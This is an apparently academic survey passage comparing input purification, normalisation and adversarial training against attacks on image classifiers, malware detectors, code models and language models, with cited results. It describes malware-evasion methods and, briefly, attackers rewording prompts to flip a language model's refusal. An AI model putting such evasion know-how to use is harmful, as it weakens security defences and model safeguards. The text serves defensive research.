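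*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) describes a harsher test, in which the attacker knows the purifier's random numbers in advance. Liu and Wei report that this lowers DiffPure's accuracy to 16.8 per cent. The figure shows how much the defence depends on keeping those numbers secret. It doesn't predict the defence's performance in use, because real attackers wouldn't normally know them.

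Other purifiers lost even more accuracy. In Lee and Kim's tests, GDMP, which uses the input image to guide the denoising, fell from 75.59 to 24.06 per cent, and DISCO, which doesn't use diffusion, fell from 47.18 to 0 per cent. MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide. Its developers reported 92.67 per cent, but according to Kassis and colleagues, the developers' attack had no usable gradient through that guidance. With a correct gradient, accuracy was 25.78 per cent by majority vote and 2.73 per cent if a single failure counted as a defeat.

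### Purification beside adversarial training

With averaging or a majority vote, DiffPure classifies about 40 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly at 8/255, compared with 47 per cent for the adversarially trained network from 2018. Adversarial training has since improved, partly through larger networks and extra training images from diffusion models, and the best entries on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, are above 70 per cent at the same limit.

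*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) reports 44.23 per cent on ImageNet at 4/255 for a purifier that uses much more noise than DiffPure and corrects the image during denoising to keep it near the original. It calls this a record for both purification and adversarial training, but the best adversarially trained entries on RobustBench exceed 55 per cent. Kassis and colleagues tested DiffPure with two ImageNet classifiers at the same limit, and majority voting over eight purifications kept 30 and 33 per cent.

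These comparisons are rough. NADD's figure comes from AutoAttack, which works well against fixed classifiers but can be weak against randomised ones. In Lee and Kim's tests, DiffPure's accuracy was 63.60 per cent under AutoAttack but only 46.84 per cent under projected gradient descent with averaged gradients. Studies of purifiers also tend to use only a few hundred images because each attack takes so long, while the leaderboard uses thousands.

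Newer purifiers may narrow the gap. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) combines the results of denoising at several noise levels, and *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is designed to restore the relationships between different parts of the image. Both papers report better results than earlier purifiers. Given what happened to DiffPure and MimicDiffusion, it seems sensible to wait until other researchers have attacked these purifiers before relying on the figures.

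The main argument for purification is that it doesn't require retraining the classifier. A company that has bought a classifier, or uses one too large to retrain, can put a purifier in front of it, and the same purifier can protect several classifiers. A defender can also replace the purifier without changing the classifier.

Purification may also help against attacks not anticipated in training. Athalye and colleagues note that adversarial training with one kind of pixel limit gives only limited protection against others, whereas DiffPure's diffusion model is trained without any attacks. When Lee and Kim limited the attacker to a straight-line distance of 0.5 instead of 8/255 per pixel, DiffPure kept 79.45 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10.

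But this protection has large gaps. Kassis and colleagues tested smooth changes spread over many neighbouring pixels, limited by a measure of how different two images look to people. With one of the CIFAR-10 classifiers, DiffPure's accuracy fell to 2.73 per cent, even with a majority vote over 128 purifications. An adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 0.78 per cent, so adversarial training did not protect against these changes either.

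Purification adds a step to each query that adversarial training does not, and the time this takes is a serious drawback. Nguyen and colleagues measured 4.13 seconds per ImageNet picture for DiffPure on an H100, a powerful AI processor, and 1.08 seconds for NADD. Lee and Kim's purifier, which runs the process eight times, took 46.98 seconds. At these speeds, a service that receives a million pictures a day would need about 48 H100s for DiffPure, 13 for NADD and 544 for Lee and Kim's purifier.

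Using fewer denoising steps can save much of this time. *ADBM* (2024) reports that reducing DiffPure from 100 steps to 5 lowered its clean accuracy from 90.49 to 68.75 per cent with the usual random denoising. With a method that adds no new noise while denoising, a single step gave 91.80 per cent clean accuracy and 41.41 per cent accuracy under attack.

Suppose an undefended classifier gets 95 per cent of ordinary images right and none under attack. The threshold formula from the authorship comparison, applied to Du and colleagues' figures, then shows that purifying each image once is worthwhile if attackers alter more than about 12 per cent of inputs. Averaging over 50 purifications lowers this threshold to about 4 per cent but takes 50 times as much computation.

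### Prompts for language models

A prompt is the text given to a language model. When the model decides whether to answer or refuse a request, that decision plays the role of the label, and an attacker looks for wording that changes it. An ideal normaliser would turn all prompts with the same meaning into the same text. But small differences in meaning also add up. "Summarise this letter in a few lines" is close to "in a paragraph", which is close to "in half a page", which is close to "in a page", yet the first and last requests are clearly different.

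Character clean-up avoids this difficulty by covering only a short list of changes. It might delete invisible characters, reduce repeated spaces to one and replace look-alike letters from other alphabets. Each of these rules gives an exact normal form and takes almost no time. But the rules can destroy information, such as the indentation in a Python program or a Russian word in an English question. An attacker can also get around the list by making changes that aren't on it, as the tests of word codes for misspelled text showed.

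Paraphrasing, in which a language model rewrites each prompt before the main model reads it, covers more. It may remove odd wording that an attacker chose carefully. But two prompts with the same meaning will often get different paraphrases, so paraphrasing loses the guarantee, as image purifiers do. The paraphrasing model also reads the attacker's text and may itself be misled. It can drop details that the user needs, such as an exact quotation, and it has to rewrite the whole prompt before the main model can start to answer.

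In the backdoor study on program code, language models that rewrote code in a standard style disrupted triggers made of inserted code or odd names more reliably than they disrupted stylistic triggers. Rewriting therefore seems better at removing out-of-place content than at standardising style.

Adversarial training of a language model adds no rewriting step, so the model sees the user's exact words. In the film-review experiment, it made single-character edits much less effective but modestly reduced clean accuracy. However, an attacker who can reword a whole prompt has far more options than any training run could cover.

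## How adversarial training loses accuracy and robustness

An adversarially trained classifier learns only from the altered inputs that the inner search finds. If the search misses the most damaging version $z^*$ of an input and returns a weaker version $\hat z$, then

$$\ell(f(\hat z), y) \le \ell(f(z^*), y)$$

and training lowers only the left side directly. The loss at $z^*$ may stay high without affecting the training figures. This happened in the authorship test, where the LSTM was about twice as accurate against the short search from its training as against the full one.

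### Malware detectors under stronger attacks

Gradient attacks on malware detectors with yes-or-no features often let the features take fractional values during the search and round them to 0 or 1 at the end. Rounding at 0.5 can undo the attack, because a feature moved from 0 to 0.3 goes back to 0. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, instead switched features one at a time, starting with the most changed, and stopped as soon as the detector classified the app as harmless. With the same search, the best earlier rounding method got 49.45 per cent of malicious apps past an undefended network, and the new method got all of them through. Against PAD-SMA, an adversarially trained detector, the share that got past rose from 8.25 to 36.82 per cent. Much of PAD-SMA's apparent robustness to this attack was therefore due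 to poor rounding.

Their full attack, called σ-binary, also tries to change as few features as possible. If $\delta_i$ is the change in feature $i$ and $\sigma$ is a small constant, the search approximates the number of changed features by

$$\sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}$$

Each term is 0 for an unchanged feature and close to 1 for a clearly changed one. The sum has a gradient that the search can follow, unlike an exact count of changed features.

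The table shows how often this attack succeeded against an undefended network and three adversarially trained detectors. AT-rFGSM trains on a gradient attack with random rounding, and AT-MaxMA trains on a mixture of attacks. PAD-SMA also trains on a mixture and has a second network that flags suspicious inputs. The last two columns show results for unaltered apps.

| Detector | Evasion, up to 10 changes | Evasion, up to 50 | Evasion, no limit | Clean accuracy | Harmless apps flagged |
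|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.75% | 100% | 100% | 97.38% | 3.13% |
| AT-rFGSM | 51.35% | 92.01% | 99.45% | 96.24% | 6.45% |
| AT-MaxMA | 23.32% | 65.17% | 96.62% | 94.86% | 9.61% |
| PAD-SMA | 36.34% | 89.79% | 94.56% | 94.43% | 10.43% |

Nearly every attack succeeds when there is no limit on changes. This doesn't prove that the inner search was weak, because an attacker who can change any number of features may be able to make a malicious app's feature list look like a harmless one's. The results for at most ten changes are better evidence. With that limit, the new attack got past PAD-SMA more than twice as often as any of the 15 gradient attacks in an earlier evaluation, which succeeded at most 16.55 per cent of the time even with no limit. Adversarial training still clearly helps against small changes, since AT-MaxMA cut evasion from 94.75 to 23.32 per cent.

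Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's attack edits feature lists, and some of the edited lists may not match any working app. McFadden and colleagues allowed only changes that real code would produce. Their attacker copies code fragments from harmless apps into malware, which adds features but never removes any. The tests calculated each fragment's effect on the features instead of building and running every altered app. The team hardened seven detectors in 15 rounds of attack and retraining, once against APG, which adds the fragment that helps most at each step, and once against their own attack, REPLICANT, which learns by trial and error what to add next. The table gives the average share of malware that evaded the hardened detectors.

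| Detectors trained against | APG attack | REPLICANT attack |
|---|---|---|
| APG | 35.6% | 62.4% |
| REPLICANT | 16.3% | 9.9% |

The random forest shows the difference most clearly. After training against APG, it missed only 7.8 per cent of malware altered by APG but 77.4 per cent of malware altered by REPLICANT. After training against REPLICANT, it missed less than 4 per cent in both cases. (A forest has no gradient to follow, but the developers can add the adversarial examples to its training data and build it again.)

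McFadden and colleagues attribute the gap to variety. APG is deterministic and keeps choosing from a small set of fragments, so a detector can learn to resist them. REPLICANT tries many combinations while it learns, and the team trained the detectors on every successful one. Finding new adversarial examples also takes more attacker training as the detector improves. When the amount of training per round was fixed, the supply of new examples collapsed after five rounds, so the team doubled the amount every five rounds.

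### Large gains on raw program files

A search that takes little compute can be good enough if it resembles the real attack. In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023) studied neural networks that read a program file's raw bytes. They trained the networks against three kinds of attack that leave the program working, and measured how often each kind succeeded before and after training against it.

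| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Moves blocks of code and fills the gaps | 90% | 5% |
| Replaces instructions with equivalent ones | 26% | 6% |
| Adds bytes that never run | 84% | 30% |

In most cases, training on a lower-effort version of an attack improved resistance to the full version. Training on random changes of the same types did not help, so even the low-effort version has to search for changes that mislead the network. A network trained on all three attacks almost matched the best result against each one.

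These gains needed a lot of computation. Generating one adversarial example took between 30 seconds and a few hours, so Lucas and colleagues ran more than 140 workers on 13 servers to shorten an epoch from several months to between one and ten days.

They also explain why they didn't rely on normalisation. Earlier work had successfully defended against instruction replacement by rewriting each file into the version whose bytes come first in a fixed order. But this requires disassembling the program and applying many rewrites before every classification, which may be too slow in practice. Moved code is even harder to normalise. For example, an attacker can fill the gaps with a branch whose condition is always true, which is hard to detect without running the program. A normaliser can't safely delete code without determining what the code does. Adversarial training doesn't need to undo the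 change, and it worked best against this attack.

In a later study, *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, Lucas, Lin and colleagues estimated that the earlier approach took between 12 and 463 processor-days per model. Their method, GreedyBlock, changes bytes to mislead the network without checking that the program still runs, so it trains on many inputs outside the attacker's feasible set. These extra inputs do no apparent harm here. Compared with the earlier models, GreedyBlock used 91 per cent less computation on average, while robustness was 54 per cent higher and clean accuracy 7 per cent higher. The comparison of computing time leaves out the two earlier methods that needed the least computation, which gave little robustness.

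### Changes missing from training

Even a perfect inner search covers only the changes on the defender's list. McFadden and colleagues tested incomplete lists by hardening detectors with half of the code fragments, then giving the attacker either the same half or all of them. REPLICANT got 8.7 per cent of malware past the detectors trained against it when it had the same half, and 91.3 per cent when it had all the fragments. For detectors hardened against APG, the evasion rate rose from 49.5 to 96.1 per cent. The detectors had presumably learned to discount the harmless-looking features in the fragments used in training, but still treated similar features in new fragments as signs of harmless software.

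Robustness to one kind of change can also fail to carry over to a very different kind. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) studied a Windows malware detector that turns each file into an image and updates itself every month. One of their attacks uses projected gradient descent to change the image's pixels slightly. The other, MalGuise, edits the program by rerouting function calls through added code that contains meaningless instructions. The table shows five-month averages for the evasion rates, the share of unaltered malware detected, and the training time for each monthly update.

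| Training | Pixels, up to 2/255 | Pixels, up to 8/255 | MalGuise | Unaltered malware detected | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| Pixel changes up to 2/255 | 3.2% | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| Pixel changes up to 8/255 | 1.2% | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
| MalGuise on recent malware | 100% | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| MalGuise on old and recent malware | 100% | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

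Training on pixel changes gives no clear protection against MalGuise, since the differences between 10.2, 12.9 and 13.8 per cent are small compared with the variation between months. Training on MalGuise gives no protection against pixel changes. The lack of clear protection against MalGuise matters more in practice, because real attackers are more likely to use something like it than to change every pixel of the image. Changing every pixel means changing bytes throughout the file, which would almost certainly break the program.

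The detectors also did much worse when the attacker made larger changes of the same kind. Training on changes of up to 2/255 reduced the evasion rate to 3.2 per cent at that limit, but the rate was still 75.9 per cent at 8/255.

Training on one attack sometimes helps against others. In the tests on raw program files, it reduced the success of some other attacks by up to 65 per cent. Adding bytes and moving code both insert misleading bytes into the file, so a network that learns to ignore them in one attack may also ignore them in the other. A defender who can't predict the attack should therefore train on several kinds, as Lucas and colleagues did, but this doesn't guarantee protection against a new one.

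Detectors also have to keep up as malware and harmless software gradually change. McFadden and colleagues followed their Android detectors for three years and compared ways to keep them up to date. In the table, F1 is a score from 0 to 100 that is high only if a detector finds most malware and most of the apps it flags are malware. The monthly updates use 400 newly labelled apps that the detector could not classify confidently.

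| Method | F1 over three years | Malware that evades detection |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 26.7 | 99.9% |
| Monthly updates | 49.8 | 98.2% |
| Adversarial training once | 29.5 | 0.1% |
| Adversarial training once, then monthly updates | 47.9 | 19.4% |
| Monthly updates that include new adversarial examples | 49.0 | 0.6% |

Ordinary updates restore much of the accuracy lost to drift but gradually weaken the robustness gained from earlier adversarial training. Running one round of attack and retraining on each month's new malware avoids most of this loss. The evasion rates are optimistic because the attacker in this test keeps using what it learned in the original training period, whereas a real malware author could study the updated detector and try new code fragments.

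### Accuracy lost on unaltered inputs

Adversarial training often lowers clean accuracy, but some of this loss may be avoidable. Let $C^*$ be the highest clean accuracy that any classifier can reach, and let $C_R$ be the highest clean accuracy among classifiers with the best possible robust accuracy. The unavoidable loss is $C^* - C_R$. In the earlier example with two interchangeable inputs of probability 0.6 and 0.4 and different labels, $C^*$ is 1 and $C_R$ is 0.6, so any classifier with the best possible robust accuracy loses 40 points of clean accuracy. Any further loss comes from limited data, a network that is too small or an imperfect training method.

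The conflict graphs that Bhagoji and colleagues calculated suggest that the unavoidable loss is small for photographs, because the CIFAR-10 training images in their tests had no conflicts up to a straight-line distance of about 4. If each of an image's 3,072 colour values changes by the usual maximum of 8/255, the total distance is

$$\sqrt{3072} \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 1.74$$

A classifier could therefore in principle label all of these images correctly under every permitted change, though new photographs might still conflict.

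*Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) gives a rough idea of how much the other causes matter. It compares a new method, RPAT++, with ReBAT, the earlier method that RPAT++ builds on. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy for a small network, a large network, and a large network also trained on images with patches pasted in from other images. The attack is AutoAttack, with changes of up to 8/255.

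| Network and data | ReBAT: clean / attacked | RPAT++: clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Small network | 82.09 / 50.72 | 82.63 / 51.00 |
| Large network | 85.25 / 54.78 | 86.76 / 54.97 |
| Large network, mixed images | 86.66 / 55.64 | 87.57 / 55.79 |

With RPAT++, the larger network adds about four points to both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Mixing the images adds about 0.8 points to both. Compared with ReBAT, the new training method adds 0.5 to 1.5 points to clean accuracy and less than 0.3 points to accuracy under attack. The best accuracy on unaltered images is still more than six points below the 94 per cent that undefended networks typically reach.

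Wang and Liu developed the method after comparing a network's raw class scores before and after an attack. In an adversarially trained network, the scores changed less for images where the attack succeeded than for images where it failed. In a normally trained network with random changes, the opposite was true. They conclude that adversarial training teaches the network to ignore changes to difficult images so thoroughly that it no longer learns where to put the boundary between classes. The measurement doesn't establish that cause, because an image the network is unsure about may need only a small change in its scores to get a different label.

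Their remedy is to make the scores change steadily as the image changes. Let $s(x)$ be the scores for the original image, let $z$ be the altered image, and let $m = x + \alpha(z - x)$ be an image part of the way between them. Besides the usual loss, training penalises any difference between the two sides of

$$\frac{s(m) - s(x)}{\alpha} = \frac{s(z) - s(m)}{1 - \alpha}$$

One penalty trains the network so that its scores change linearly between an original image and its adversarially altered version. If the score for "cat" is 4 on the original and 1 on the altered image, for example, it should be 2.5 for an image halfway between them. Adding this penalty to standard adversarial training with a small network raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.92 to 83.20 per cent and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74 to 48.00 per cent. Clean accuracy rose more on Tiny-ImageNet, from 46.32 to 47.68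 per cent. However, adding the penalty to another method, MART, lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 77.93 to 75.44 per cent.

For malware detectors, the main drawback of adversarial training is false alarms, which can be hard to see in overall accuracy. In the tests by Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, AT-MaxMA's clean accuracy was only 2.5 points below that of the undefended network, but it wrongly flagged harmless apps at a rate of about 961 per 10,000 instead of 313. It also caught more malicious apps, including about 714 more out of every 1,000 that an attacker had altered in up to ten features. It missed 0.77 per cent of unaltered malicious apps, compared with 2.13 per cent for the undefended network. The training seems to have made the detector more likely to classify any app as malicious.

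Poor choices of training data cause some of the accuracy loss. When Li and colleagues used MalGuise to alter only the recent malware in the training set, the detector found 70.0 per cent of unaltered malware, almost the same as without a defence. Altering the older malware as well reduced this to 31.3 per cent, while evasion fell by only two points. They think the altered old files resembled neither ordinary old malware nor the new malware that the detector had to find.

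Adversarial training can help on unaltered inputs once they start to differ from the training data. The detectors that McFadden and colleagues hardened against REPLICANT had a lower average F1 than the originals in the first month (74.8 against 80.4), but a slightly higher one over three years without updates (29.5 against 26.7). Both long-term scores are poor, so adversarial training is not a substitute for updating the detector.

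### Ignoring changes that alter the correct label

Adversarial training can also make a classifier too robust. If the feasible set includes inputs that really belong to another class, the classifier learns to mislabel them.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for such inputs among MNIST's handwritten digits. They call an altered image an *invariance-based adversarial example* if its correct label has changed but the classifier's answer has not. To make one automatically, they took a digit, searched for the most similar image of a different digit, and moved the original towards it as far as the limit on pixel changes allowed. The search included slightly rotated and shifted images. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand with an image editor.

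Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. The researchers counted an alteration as successful if at least 70 per cent of the labels for that image were the same new digit. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a limit of 0.4 allows changes of up to 40 per cent of the range.

| Limit per pixel | Automatic alterations that changed the label | Alterations by hand that changed the label |
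|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

People agreed almost perfectly on the unaltered digits, so the new labels they gave the altered ones are unlikely to be careless mistakes. In a separate test with no limit on how much each pixel could change, 55 per cent of the automatic alterations changed the label. Those that did altered an average of 26 of the 784 pixels.

The researchers then tested a classifier that is mathematically proven to label at least 87 per cent of the test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automatically generated examples at this limit, it gave the original label 96 per cent of the time, but its labels matched people's only 63 per cent of the time. On the examples made by hand, they matched 12 per cent of the time, little better than guessing among ten digits. The proof is correct, but it treats the original label as the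 right answer even when people see a different digit.

An undefended network also made many mistakes on these images, but fewer. Among the automatic alterations with a limit of 0.3 that changed people's answer, its answer matched theirs for 33 per cent, while a network adversarially trained at that limit matched none. There were only about 20 such images, so the percentages are uncertain. Across a range of networks, larger limits in training led to fewer matches with people's answers. Even networks trained with limits below 0.1 did worse on these images than undefended ones.

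Ordinary tests don't reveal the problem because datasets rarely contain such borderline images. Suppose an input has two values. The first is either 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign determines the correct label. The second is either 1 or −1, and its sign matches the first in 95 per cent of the data. If an attacker can change each value by up to 0.99, a classifier that uses the first value has a robust accuracy of zero, while one that uses the second has a robust accuracy of 95 per cent. Adversarial training therefore favours the second value. An attacker can then move the first value from 0.5 to −0.49, which changes the correct label but not the prediction. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels may play a similar role, because it is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8 and survives large pixel changes, but doesn't determine which digit it is.

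The danger is probably smaller for colour photographs, where the usual limit is 8/255, or about 0.03 on the same scale. Tramèr and colleagues cite studies in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10, and changes of 16/255 made a cat look like the print on a shower curtain. Smaller changes may be enough to mislead people when the important object takes up little of the photograph.

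Tramèr and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by slightly rotating and shifting the digits during adversarial training, so that the network would rely less on accidental clues. The resulting networks' labels matched people's more often, but networks trained with large limits still did worse than an undefended network. Wang and Liu's more recent penalty might also help, because it discourages a network from ignoring changes completely, but they tested it only on ordinary images and standard attacks, where the correct label stays the same.

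Input normalisation and adversarial training can both make a model treat inputs with different correct labels as interchangeable. A normaliser does this when it gives "at" and "about" the same code, and an adversarially trained network does it when it learns to ignore the strokes that turn a 3 into a 5. The normaliser merges these words even when nobody attacks, so clean accuracy falls. The network, however, can keep both its clean accuracy and its measured robust accuracy if the dataset contains no digits between a 3 and a 5.

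In both cases, the remedy is a better feasible set, but a simple distance limit can't provide one for images. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as classifying the images perfectly. With such a distance, a classifier could copy the label of the nearest known example. For programs, a defender can replace the distance with rules that preserve a program's behaviour, although even these can remove clues to the correct label, as with the zip tools and ransomware. Over-merging is also easier to find in a normaliser with explicit rules. A developer can print a list of the words that share a code, whereas finding out which differences between images don't affect a neural network's output may require new test images and people to label them.

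## Ways of combining the two defences

A defender can normalise some of an attacker's changes, such as swaps between interchangeable API calls, and train against others, such as added calls.

### Normalising reversible changes and training against the rest

Wang and colleagues proposed this combination in their 2020 preprint. The developer chooses a part $R'$ of the attacker's relation $R$, builds a normaliser $N'$ for it, and adversarially trains the classifier on the normalised inputs:

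$$\min_f \max_A \sum_{(x,y)} \ell\big(f(A(N'(x))), y\big)$$

Here $A$ is an attack that alters each normal form. In use, the system predicts $f(N'(x))$.

The developer chooses $R'$ by starting with the reversible changes. They can then add one-way changes if merging the inputs would hardly lower the best robust accuracy, for example because those inputs nearly always have the same label. Adversarial training handles the remaining changes, such as code injection.

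The preprint proves that if $R'$ is reversible, the combination has the same best robust accuracy as adversarial training alone. As with merging equivalence groups in general, this is because an attacker who can reach one member of a group formed by $R'$ can reach all of them, so a classifier with the best robust accuracy loses no robust accuracy by giving the whole group one label.

The theorem assumes that the developer can choose from all possible labelling functions and finds the exact optimum. Real networks are limited in size, and their training stops at an approximate solution. Normalisation can make the right labelling easier or harder for a limited model to learn, as the earlier examples with linear models showed, and the theorem gives no way to predict which.

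The combination therefore can't beat a perfect version of adversarial training. It can only help by improving an imperfect search or an imperfect classifier. Normalisation can make the search much smaller, because it reduces all the combinations of interchangeable calls to one, leaving only other changes to search.

### Attacking before or after normalisation

In training, the developer normalises an input and then attacks it, but in use the attacker alters the input before the system normalises it. The classifier therefore learns from inputs of the form $A(N'(x))$ but receives inputs of the form $N'(A(x))$, and these can differ.

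Suppose the normaliser turns every for loop into a while loop, and the attacker can insert junk code only into for loops. Nothing can remove the junk once it is inserted. If the search in training uses only the changes outside $R'$, it starts from a program without for loops and so cannot insert junk. But a real attacker can turn a while loop into a for loop and then insert the junk. The normaliser then produces a while loop with junk in it, which the classifier has never seen.

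The preprint's proof covers only attacks that start from the normal form and use the remaining changes. The argument above also covers attackers who mix both kinds of change, so a classifier that resists them as well as possible exists. But training that searches only the preprint's narrower set of attacks may not find it.

The narrower search is enough if, whenever a remaining change turns $z$ into $w$, either the normal forms $N'(z)$ and $N'(w)$ are equal or the remaining changes can turn $N'(z)$ into $N'(w)$. Every chain of changes an attacker might use then corresponds to a chain the search could have tried.

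If this condition fails, the developer can search over all the attacker's changes and normalise each candidate before computing its loss:

$$\min_f \sum_{(x,y)} \max_{z \in T(x)} \ell\big(f(N'(z)), y\big)$$

This trains the classifier on exactly what it will receive in use, but it requires running the normaliser on every candidate. That takes little time if normalising means taking a logical OR. In the authorship experiment, normalising one file took about 26 seconds, so normalising every candidate would have made an already slow search much slower.

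### A malware detector that combines both

The malware experiment of Wang and colleagues meets the condition. Its normaliser merges each group of interchangeable calls among the 22,761 API features into a single feature. If an attacker adds a call, the merged feature for its group either stays at 1 or changes from 0 to 1, which is an addition to the merged list. The search during training can therefore reach every list the detector might receive.

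The Sleipnir dataset contains 34,995 malicious and 19,696 harmless programs. The researchers took 19,000 of each and used 60 per cent for training, 20 per cent for choosing the best version of each model and 20 per cent for testing. They repeated this with five different splits. The attacker could add calls and replace existing ones with interchangeable calls, and an attack counted as successful if any of three search methods fooled the detector. The table shows percentages with standard deviations.

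| Detector | Malware missed, no attack | Malware missed under attack | Harmless programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 6.2 ± 0.6 | 100 ± 0.0 | 10.0 ± 0.6 |
| Trained against added calls only | 6.4 ± 0.5 | 89.9 ± 7.8 | 10.7 ± 0.3 |
| Trained against additions and substitutions | 5.8 ± 0.9 | 27.9 ± 8.2 | 12.1 ± 1.2 |
| Normalised, then trained against additions | 5.0 ± 0.4 | 5.5 ± 0.5 | 11.9 ± 1.2 |

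On about 3,800 malicious test programs, the combined detector missed roughly 210 under attack and the adversarially trained one 1,060.

Most of this gap comes from one search method, GreedyByGroup. For each group of interchangeable calls, it looks for the combination that raises the loss most, and then it puts the results together. This was too slow to run during training, so adversarial training used two faster gradient-based attacks, and the detector wasn't trained against the combinations that GreedyByGroup found. The combined detector didn't need that training because normalisation removes the choice within each group.

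The combination is less certain to withstand added calls. Its 5.5 per cent was measured against particular attacks, and a better search might find more harmful additions. On Android malware, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's newer attack got past adversarially trained detectors far more often than earlier attacks had. A defender who wants proof of robustness could put a monotonic detector behind the normaliser. Substituting calls leaves the merged features unchanged and adding calls can only raise them, so neither could lower the detector's score. But monotonic detectors were often less accurate in tests by Gimenez and colleagues.

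The attacker in this experiment also substituted calls only within the groups that the normaliser merges. The researchers identified these groups by patterns in function names, but a real malware author may know of interchangeable functions with unrelated names. The normaliser would not protect against those substitutions.

The detector trained against substitutions and the one that normalises them each flagged about two percentage points more of the harmless programs than the undefended detector did, though the difference isn't much larger than the variation between splits. If half of all programs are malicious, the combined detector makes fewer mistakes than the undefended one once attackers disguise about 0.75 per cent of the malware. If less than about 2 per cent of programs are malicious, the undefended detector makes fewer mistakes even when attackers disguise all the malware, because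 the combined detector's extra false alarms outnumber its extra detections. These comparisons treat a false alarm and a missed piece of malware as equally bad, which security teams rarely do.

### Colour shifts and the corner pixel

The 2020 preprint also tests the combination on CIFAR-10 photographs. The attacker first changes each pixel value by up to 4/255 with projected gradient descent, then shifts the hue of the whole image. Hue is a colour's position on the colour wheel, which runs from red through yellow, green and blue back to red. Because every pixel's hue shifts by the same amount, shifting back restores the image. The attacker tries 20 evenly spaced shifts and keeps the most damaging one.

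The normaliser turns the colour wheel until the pixel in the top left corner is red. The developer then trains the network against small pixel changes only. Wang and colleagues compared this with adversarial training against pixel changes alone and against both changes together:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against pixel changes | 78.6 ± 0.7 | 28.5 ± 0.6 |
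| Trained against pixel and hue changes | 73.7 ± 1.2 | 50.0 ± 0.8 |
| Hue normalised, trained against pixel changes | 73.4 ± 1.0 | 54.9 ± 1.2 |

The combination is about five points more accurate under attack than training against both changes, and its clean accuracy is almost the same. Both methods lose about five points of clean accuracy compared with training against pixel changes alone. The normalised network may lose accuracy because an object's colour now depends on its background. For example, a red car comes out green if the corner shows blue sky, and blue if it shows green grass.

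The attack was weak. It took only three steps of 2/255, which is enough to reach the limit of 4/255 but leaves little room to correct a bad start. All the accuracies under attack are therefore probably too high, and an attack with more steps could also change the gap between the two defences.

The corner pixel is a more serious problem because the attacker can change it too. Suppose its red, green and blue values are 100, 100 and 104, a slightly bluish grey. Changing them to 104, 100 and 100 stays within the limit but makes the pixel reddish, turning its hue 120 degrees around the colour wheel. The normaliser then shifts the whole image by a different amount, and every object changes colour. A vivid corner is much safer. If its values are 200, 50 and 50, changes of up to 4 can turn its hue by only about 3 degrees.

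For images with a greyish corner, an attacker could thus change one pixel out of 1,024 and regain much of the choice of hue that the normaliser should have removed. Training doesn't include this case, because the pixel attack comes after normalisation. Wang and colleagues describe no attack that targets the corner, so the test doesn't show that the combination would keep its lead against one. The damage might be limited, because the network has been trained on objects in many colours. The theorem doesn't settle the question either, because it assumes that an attacker can chain changes freely, which a pixel limit measured from the original image doesn't allow.

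A better normaliser could use the average colour of the whole image, which small pixel changes can shift only slightly. But if that average is close to grey, even a slight shift can change its hue a lot, much as weak gradients make the angle unstable in orbit mapping. Attacking the whole system, including the normaliser, during training would at least let the network learn from such cases.

### Cleaning text for a retrained model

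Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov (2022), in *Adversarial Text Normalization*, combined the defences more simply. They placed a normaliser in front of language models that other researchers had already retrained on adversarial examples, and did no further training. Some of the models detect hate speech. Over several rounds, people had written texts to fool these models and developers had retrained them on those texts.

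The normaliser is a set of rules that undo character tricks. It removes punctuation and spaces that split up words, replaces decorative fonts and foreign look-alike letters with ordinary ones, and restores censored words such as "k\*\*\*". It handles about 77 texts per second on a server processor. It leaves ordinary text nearly unchanged, so the model doesn't have to learn a new normal form. The table shows scores out of 100 for a hate-speech model retrained on all the rounds.

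| Change to the text | Without normaliser | With normaliser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.27 | 80.27 |
| Invisible characters | 46.87 | 80.38 |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 59.34 | 79.08 |
| Decorative fonts | 50.43 | 78.91 |
| Inserted punctuation | 50.74 | 56.43 |
| Inserted spaces | 45.84 | 52.05 |
| Look-alike keyboard characters, such as @ for a | 56.17 | 56.19 |
| Typos | 61.81 | 61.74 |

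Retraining on texts written by people evidently did not prepare the model for invisible characters or unusual fonts. The normaliser reverses these almost perfectly because the original text is obvious. Inserted spaces are harder to reverse because ordinary text also contains spaces. The normaliser doesn't cover typos or most look-alike keyboard characters, so it gives no real benefit against them.

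The normaliser also did little against skilled attackers. A security team wrote 98 hateful texts designed to escape detection, first with tricks they knew from the internet and then with access to the normaliser's code. The normaliser raised the average score of five models only from 39.52 to 41.32. Many of the texts used typos and keyboard look-alikes.

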